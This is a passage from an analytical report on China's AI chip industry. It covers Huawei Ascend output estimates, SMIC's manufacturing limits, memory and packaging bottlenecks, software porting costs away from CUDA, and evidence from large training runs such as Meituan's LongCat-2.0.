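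Huawei has since planned much larger systems. In 2025, it announced a design for the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which links 15,488 Ascend 960 accelerators, 40 times as many as the CloudMatrix. It planned to release the Ascend 960 in 2027. In May, Cao described an "arms race" among Chinese cities and technology companies to build clusters on this scale, with 10,000 or more accelerators.

### Designing a chip and making one

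Cao's April story on Dishan Technology's 2-nanometre AI chip illustrates why a Chinese chip design is weak evidence of what Chinese foundries can make. To design a chip, a company works out what the circuits should do, arranges the transistors according to a foundry's rules and checks the result in simulations and prototypes. This takes skilled engineers and expensive software, but no lithography machines. The foundry then has to print the design many thousands of times with few faults. No Chinese foundry can do this for Dishan's chip, and US rules restrict foreign foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

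SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, is in the 7-nanometre class. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip made with it and found that some of its metal lines were 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than on Intel's leading process, 18A. But SMIC was 38 per cent behind Intel in transistor density, according to James (2026) in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that the chip also used significantly more energy than its foreign rivals.

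SMIC has done impressive work with DUV machines, which can't draw lines closer together than about 76 nanometres in one exposure. It has to build up finer patterns in several rounds. Each round takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so SMIC gets fewer finished wafers from each machine and fewer working chips from each wafer. The lack of EUV machines therefore limits how many advanced chips China can make as well as how good they are.

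### Packaging, photoresist and mature chips

An accelerator also needs advanced packaging, the step that joins its processor dies (the separate pieces of silicon) to stacks of fast memory. Cao explained in the South China Morning Post on 26 February why SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company that had just received approval to list in Shanghai, mattered to the country's AI chips. Better packaging lets Huawei combine two modest dies into one stronger accelerator and waste fewer good dies in assembly, but it can't make up for a shortage of dies from SMIC.

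Photoresist is another possible bottleneck. On 16 March Cao reported on Chinese efforts to break the hold of American and Japanese suppliers. On 23 April she and Deng reported that the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz since early March had cut supplies of naphtha, an oil product that chemical makers need for photoresist. A Chinese photoresist factory would solve the problem of foreign suppliers but would still need naphtha. The shortage also affected chipmakers across Asia, so it did not necessarily put China further behind.

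On 11 May Cao reported that SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, had advised the industry to invest in mature chips and specialised processes, which he called important for "supply chain security", instead of chasing the hype around the newest nodes. He has a point, because factories that make cars and appliances would stop without mature chips, and China can make these with tools it already has. But his strategy would not supply AI developers, and it might leave them with fewer advanced chips, since some DUV machines can make both kinds.

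The Semicon China forecast of a 42 per cent share of mainstream capacity fits Chang's strategy well, but China could reach that share without increasing its output of Ascend chips.

### What SMIC's revenue can't show

SMIC's 2026 results are strong, but they can't be used to measure its output of advanced AI chips, because most of its revenue comes from mature chips and it doesn't break its sales down by process node. Revenue was US$3.0 billion in the second quarter, when SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity, and US$3.19 billion in the third. The action plan that Cao covered on 27 March promised further growth from both existing business and new sources.

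By a rough calculation, Ascend chips could account for only a small share of that revenue. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026. Each contains two large dies, and a 12-inch wafer fits about 80 dies. If 40 per cent of the dies work, each wafer yields enough for 16 accelerators, and Huawei would need about 37,500 wafers for the year.

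SMIC's total capacity in late 2025 was equivalent to about 450,000 such wafers a month, so the whole Ascend order would take less than 1 per cent of it. At an assumed price of US$10,000 a wafer, the order would bring in US$375 million a year, or about 3 per cent of SMIC's revenue. SMIC's sales grew by about US$190 million between the second and third quarters, twice what the order would add in a quarter. Huawei's output could therefore double or halve without a clear effect on SMIC's accounts. The change would also be hard to see in SMIC's utilisation rate, which is an average across all its factories.

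### How many Ascend chips?

Huawei publishes little about its accelerators. Chen reported in *Trump's new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei's secretive Ascend AI chips* that the only public information about them came from outside firms that took the chips apart. Estimates of output therefore rely on leaks, government statements and guesses about factory equipment.

The estimates also count different things. The Trump administration's figure of 200,000 a year, from 2025, refers to finished accelerators. Bloomberg's report gave 600,000 for the 910C in 2026, but up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range, or 800,000 accelerators if each used two. Some of the early supply came from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries.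 The number of accelerators built from that stock doesn't show whether SMIC can replace it.

The best public figure for yield is also old. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, twice the share a year earlier. Raising that to 60 per cent would increase output by half without new machines, so better yields could increase output faster than new factories.

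Even by the high estimates, Huawei is far behind. A year's output of 600,000 accelerators would fill only 38 systems the size of the Atlas 960. Chris McGuire, who endorsed the MATCH Act, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. Huawei would have to produce several times more than he estimated to meet China's demand. It can probably equip a few dozen very large clusters a year, enough for some leading developers but not for the whole country.

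Memory supply may limit Huawei's production before SMIC's capacity does. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and Huawei has since drawn on stockpiles. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main hope for a domestic supply, could make about two million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per Ascend 910C, that is enough for 250,000 accelerators, less than half of what Huawei planned to build.

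## Can domestic chips replace Nvidia's for Chinese AI developers?

In "Beyond Nvidia", her explainer of 1 June, Cao writes that Chinese chip designers can make either versatile GPUs or more specialised ASICs. She says the industry now wants a range of domestic chips that can reliably support DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, rather than a single copy of Nvidia. Chinese chips already run many finished models. They can also train new ones, but this takes more chips and much more engineering than training on Nvidia's, and leading Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

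### Two kinds of chip

Moore Threads, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX make GPUs. According to Cao, the technology giants are pursuing ASICs, which include Huawei's Ascend chips. Cambricon also makes ASICs. The two categories overlap, because Nvidia's GPUs have long contained units that only multiply matrices, and programmers can write new software for Ascend chips.

The difference between a GPU and an Ascend chip matters most when AI models change. A GPU runs thousands of small threads, each of which can fetch its own data, and it switches to another thread when one has to wait. An Ascend chip applies one instruction to a whole block of numbers and has a large unit for multiplying matrices. This design works very well if the data arrives in neat blocks.

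*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on Ascend 910C chips. The main matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix unit more than 90 per cent busy. But V4-Pro also uses sparse attention, which saves work by using only selected parts of a long text, so the chip has to collect data from scattered places in its memory. During these steps, its vector units did arithmetic only about 9.5 per cent of the time. Sparse attention took about a quarter of all computing time, more than the main matrix multiplications.

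GPUs also slow down when data is scattered, so the measurement doesn't prove that a GPU would have done much better. It does illustrate the usual risk of designing an ASIC, which is having to guess years ahead what models will need.

Dongfang Suanxin, a start-up that Cao covered on 5 July, wants to avoid the choice with "software-defined" chips, in which software can rearrange the circuits for different tasks. It also stacks memory close to the processor, which helps because a chip running a model spends much of its time waiting for data. Its head, Wei Shaojun, is vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The company says it relies entirely on Chinese suppliers. If so, American sanctions would hurt it less, but it would have to compete with Huawei for scarce factory capacity.

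### The cost of leaving CUDA

AI developers usually write in a framework such as PyTorch rather than programming the chip directly. For each operation in the model, the framework calls a small program called a kernel. Nvidia and its customers have spent almost twenty years writing and tuning kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips can keep much of its own code, but it has to check that every kernel it needs exists, gives the right results and runs fast. It then has to write or rewrite the kernels that are missing, wrong or slow, and work out again how to divide the model among the chips.

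*SLAI T-Rex* reports that with publicly available software settings, only 11.67 per cent of the chips' theoretical computing power went into the model's arithmetic. The team then divided the model differently, shared work with ordinary processors and rewrote the slowest kernels, raising this to 34.22 per cent. A company without engineers who can do this would need almost three times as many chips for the same job. The team also built an AI agent to tune kernels, so leaving CUDA may become easier as AI gets better at programming.

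Chip companies try to do some of this work for their customers. In February, Moore Threads made its S5000 GPU compatible with three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, Cao reported in the South China Morning Post. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters, and V4-Pro is more than 40 times as large. Running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B doesn't show that the chip could train a model of that size.

Such compatibility has become common. More than ten Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to a new model from AI company SenseTime on the day of its release in November, according to the Global Times story *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). Fast adaptation is useful to developers, but if so many companies can do it, it is weak evidence of which ones make good chips.

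### Sales during a shortage

Biren tripled its revenue to 1.03 billion yuan in 2025, more than analysts expected. Iluvatar CoreX's revenue more than doubled, but both companies were still losing money, according to Cao and Ben Jiang's story in March. In February, Cao reported that 2025 revenue had surged at Hygon, a processor designer, and Sugon, which builds supercomputers.

The GPU makers' growth continued in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Rising Revenues Mask Profit Hurdles for China’s GPU Quartet* (2026):

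| | Revenue (million yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 1,700 | 147.4% | Loss, 95.7% smaller |
| MetaX | 1,300 | 44.7% | Profit of 612 million |
| Biren | 1,200 | nearly 2,000% | Loss, 76.4% smaller |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 946 | 191.6% | Profit of 106 million |

Two of these figures are less impressive than they look. MetaX made 887 million yuan on financial investments and would probably have lost money without them. Biren's growth rate implies that its revenue was only about 60 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and about 970 million in the second, so revenue grew by about a quarter in the following half-year.

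The four GPU makers together earned about 5.1 billion yuan (US$770 million) in six months. That is less than a third of the US$2.4 billion Nvidia earned in China from licensed chips in its August-to-October quarter. Cambricon alone took in 2.89 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU maker Cambricon's Q1 revenue hits $423 million* (2026), more than their combined quarterly average. Chinese customers are therefore buying plenty of ASICs, which is consistent with Cao's explainer.

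These sales are weak evidence of quality, because buyers have few alternatives. Chinese demand for AI computing rose 417 per cent in the first quarter while supply rose 128 per cent, according to figures from a government research academy cited in the Caixin Global story.

Nearly 70 per cent of Iluvatar's revenue came from inference chips and about 30 per cent from training chips. ByteDance was in talks to buy at least 50,000 Iluvatar chips, mostly for its Doubao model, according to a Reuters report relayed by Bamboo Works. The same report put the domestic share of China's market for AI accelerator servers at nearly 41 per cent in 2025. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the country's AI chip market at 55 per cent that year.

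### Why counting cards misleads

Chinese cities and companies measure their huge new clusters in cards, meaning accelerators. tech360.tv's *China Races to Build Massive AI Computing Clusters*, which summarizes Cao's May story, lists a cluster of Huawei chips that opened in Shenzhen in March, a 60,000-card cluster that Sugon built in Zhengzhou, and Alibaba's Zhenwu cluster in Guangdong, a joint project with China Telecom.

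Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 560,000 of its Zhenwu M890 chips, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute*. That is almost as many as the number of Ascend 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026, and it would make Alibaba a major supplier, but both the figure and who manufactured the chips still need to be confirmed. Sinolytics also warns against ranking vendors by their announcements, because some count the cards in a rack, some count the cards in a whole cluster, and some count the chips they have delivered.

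Even an accurate count of cards doesn't measure useful computing, which is the number of cards multiplied by each card's peak speed, the share of the time that the cluster is running, and the share of the peak that goes into the model's arithmetic. Ten thousand Ascend 910Cs have a combined peak of about 7,800 petaflops. At the efficiencies that the Shenzhen team measured before and after tuning, they would deliver about 910 and 2,670 petaflops. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips delivers about one petaflop if it achieves 40 per cent of its peak, so the 10,000 Huawei cards would do the work of about 900 Blackwell chips before tuning and 2,700 after it.

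An unreliable cluster spends less time running. If each card failed once in five years, a training run on 10,000 cards would lose one about every four and a half hours, and a run on 100,000 would lose one every 26 minutes. Each failure can stop the whole run, which then restarts from its last saved state. This is one reason to be cautious about the 100,000-card machine that, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), Sugon presented in Shanghai in July. An industry source in Jiemian News' *From chips to systems* (2026) thought China could broadly manage clusters of 10,000 cards but would find it far harder to keep a network of 100,000 stable.

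Connections between the cards matter as much. At the Shanghai conference, many companies showed supernodes, groups of chips linked so closely that they work almost like one computer. Cao and Chen's *What is a supernode, and why does it matter* quotes the head of a computing provider as saying that putting enough GPUs together "is definitely not" sufficient to make one. Mixing brands makes it even harder. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) reported that experts were already warning about this when local governments pressed data centres to use domestic hardware.

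The utilisation rates that operators often quote can be misleading. The Shenzhen cluster has about 14,000 Ascend 910Cs and a utilisation rate of 92 per cent, according to the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. That figure appears to measure how much of the cluster customers are using. A card can run all day while using only 12 per cent of its computing power for useful arithmetic.

Two other stories by Cao concern help from outside the chip industry. On 7 April she wrote about an underwater data centre near Shanghai, which she described as the first in the world with a direct link to an offshore wind farm. According to her headline, such centres could "ease AI computing bottleneck". They can provide cheap power and cooling, which helps with chips that need more electricity than Nvidia's, but the main shortage is of chips.

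In March she reported that entrepreneurs and scholars had asked Beijing for more support, including help to speed up the commercial use of AI chips. The request suggests that finding customers was still a concern for some of them, even though demand was growing fast. Government orders can give a chipmaker the users it needs to improve its software, but they can also fill data centres with cards that nobody uses well. A consultant in the tech360.tv summary accepted that there would "certainly be some waste".

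### DeepSeek's job advertisements

In April, Cao inferred from job advertisements that DeepSeek might expand in Ulanqab. The inference was sound, because one of the advertisements was for managers to oversee data-centre launches. But the advertisements did not indicate how many chips DeepSeek would install there, when it would install them, or whose chips it would use.

DeepSeek released V4-Pro later that month. The model was already almost finished, so servers that DeepSeek had yet to install can't have trained it. Any new capacity in Ulanqab was more likely for running V4 or training its successor. DeepSeek had said it was moving to Huawei's chips, and the Shenzhen team later continued V4-Pro's training on them. Neither fact shows which chips DeepSeek used for the original training.

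An analyst at the research firm Omdia said in November that Chinese companies were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The same article cites a December 2025 report in The Information that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for a new model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the claim far-fetched. Kok and colleagues report that DeepSeek now has to wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips.

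### Running a model and training one

In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Cao's colleague Coco Feng (2026) describes the most common view of Chinese chips, which is that they have succeeded at inference but struggled with training.

Training is harder partly because it needs far more memory. A model of V4-Pro's size, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which would fit on 13 Ascend 910Cs. During training, the chips must also store corrections to every parameter and a record of earlier corrections. With a common method, the total is about 16 bytes per parameter, or 25.6 terabytes, which would fill 200 of the chips before they store any intermediate results.

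Training chips must also keep exchanging those results. In the Shenzhen team's first profile of V4-Pro, communication took 52.2 per cent of the chips' time. Inference is less demanding because an operator can run many separate copies of a model. A fault then interrupts a few users instead of the whole system, and different copies can run on different brands of chip.

Feng reported on an attempt to use Huawei's chips for more than inference. A team that included Huawei and the Shenzhen institute said it had completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Post-training teaches a finished model to follow instructions or do particular tasks, and the team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. This was a real advance because the chips had to do every kind of calculation that training involves. But post-training uses much less data than pre-training, the first stage, in which a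 model learns from trillions of words. The Shenzhen team used only about 10,000 worked examples.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a food delivery company, provided stronger evidence on 30 June, when it released LongCat-2.0. It said it had both trained and run the model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. LongCat-2.0 is as large as V4-Pro. It was pre-trained on more than 35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to Meituan's documentation, *LongCat-2.0*. Meituan adds that no problem in training forced it to go back to an earlier version of the model.

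If this is accurate, it disproves the claim that Chinese chips can't do large-scale training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had argued only that scattered supply and frequent defects made such training "much more difficult, though not impossible". Meituan's experience fits this view. According to a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, its engineers wrote that the software community around their chips was less developed than Nvidia's, and that they had put significant effort into their own infrastructure.

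LongCat-2.0's pre-training run was large, but probably not by 2026 standards. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of a common estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

LongCat-2.0 is nevertheless a good model. Meituan reports that it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February, and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 88.9 and Gemini 94.3. Meituan ran the tests of its own model, but anyone can download LongCat-2.0 and repeat them.

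Outsiders can't check the hardware in the same way, because a model's parameters don't reveal which chips trained it. Meituan has not named the chipmaker. Many people assume the chips were Ascend 910Cs, but xyzlabs points out in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that this is a guess from technical clues such as the memory on each die. Even if Huawei supplied them, 50,000 cards would be a twelfth of the 910Cs it planned to make in 2026, and few other developers could get so many.

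### Moonshot and the overseas chips

Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July and said it came close to Anthropic's best public model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). That summer, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The company was short of computing power for inference and stopped accepting new users, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Chinese chips may suit inference better than training, but a company still needs enough of them.

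Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which the November rule on data centres abroad now threatens. This is good evidence that Moonshot can't yet replace the chips it uses overseas with domestic ones, though it is a forecast and the company would benefit from looser rules.

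Moonshot may be an extreme case. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centres provide about 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing. If development time depended only on computing power, losing 30 per cent would stretch a six-month interval between models to about eight and a half months. Doubling the interval implies a loss of about half. Start-ups are especially vulnerable because, without foreign data centres, they would have to rent from rivals such as Alibaba and Tencent.

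The larger companies are worried too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". In May, Cao reported, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company would probably spend more than planned on AI infrastructure. But in November he said it might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Alibaba designs its own accelerators, so his warning suggests that even a company with its own chips can't get enough of them to replace Nvidia's.

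The delays have other causes besides chips. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of the sources in The Business Times partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The new computing rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, better model design could make up for some of the missing chips.
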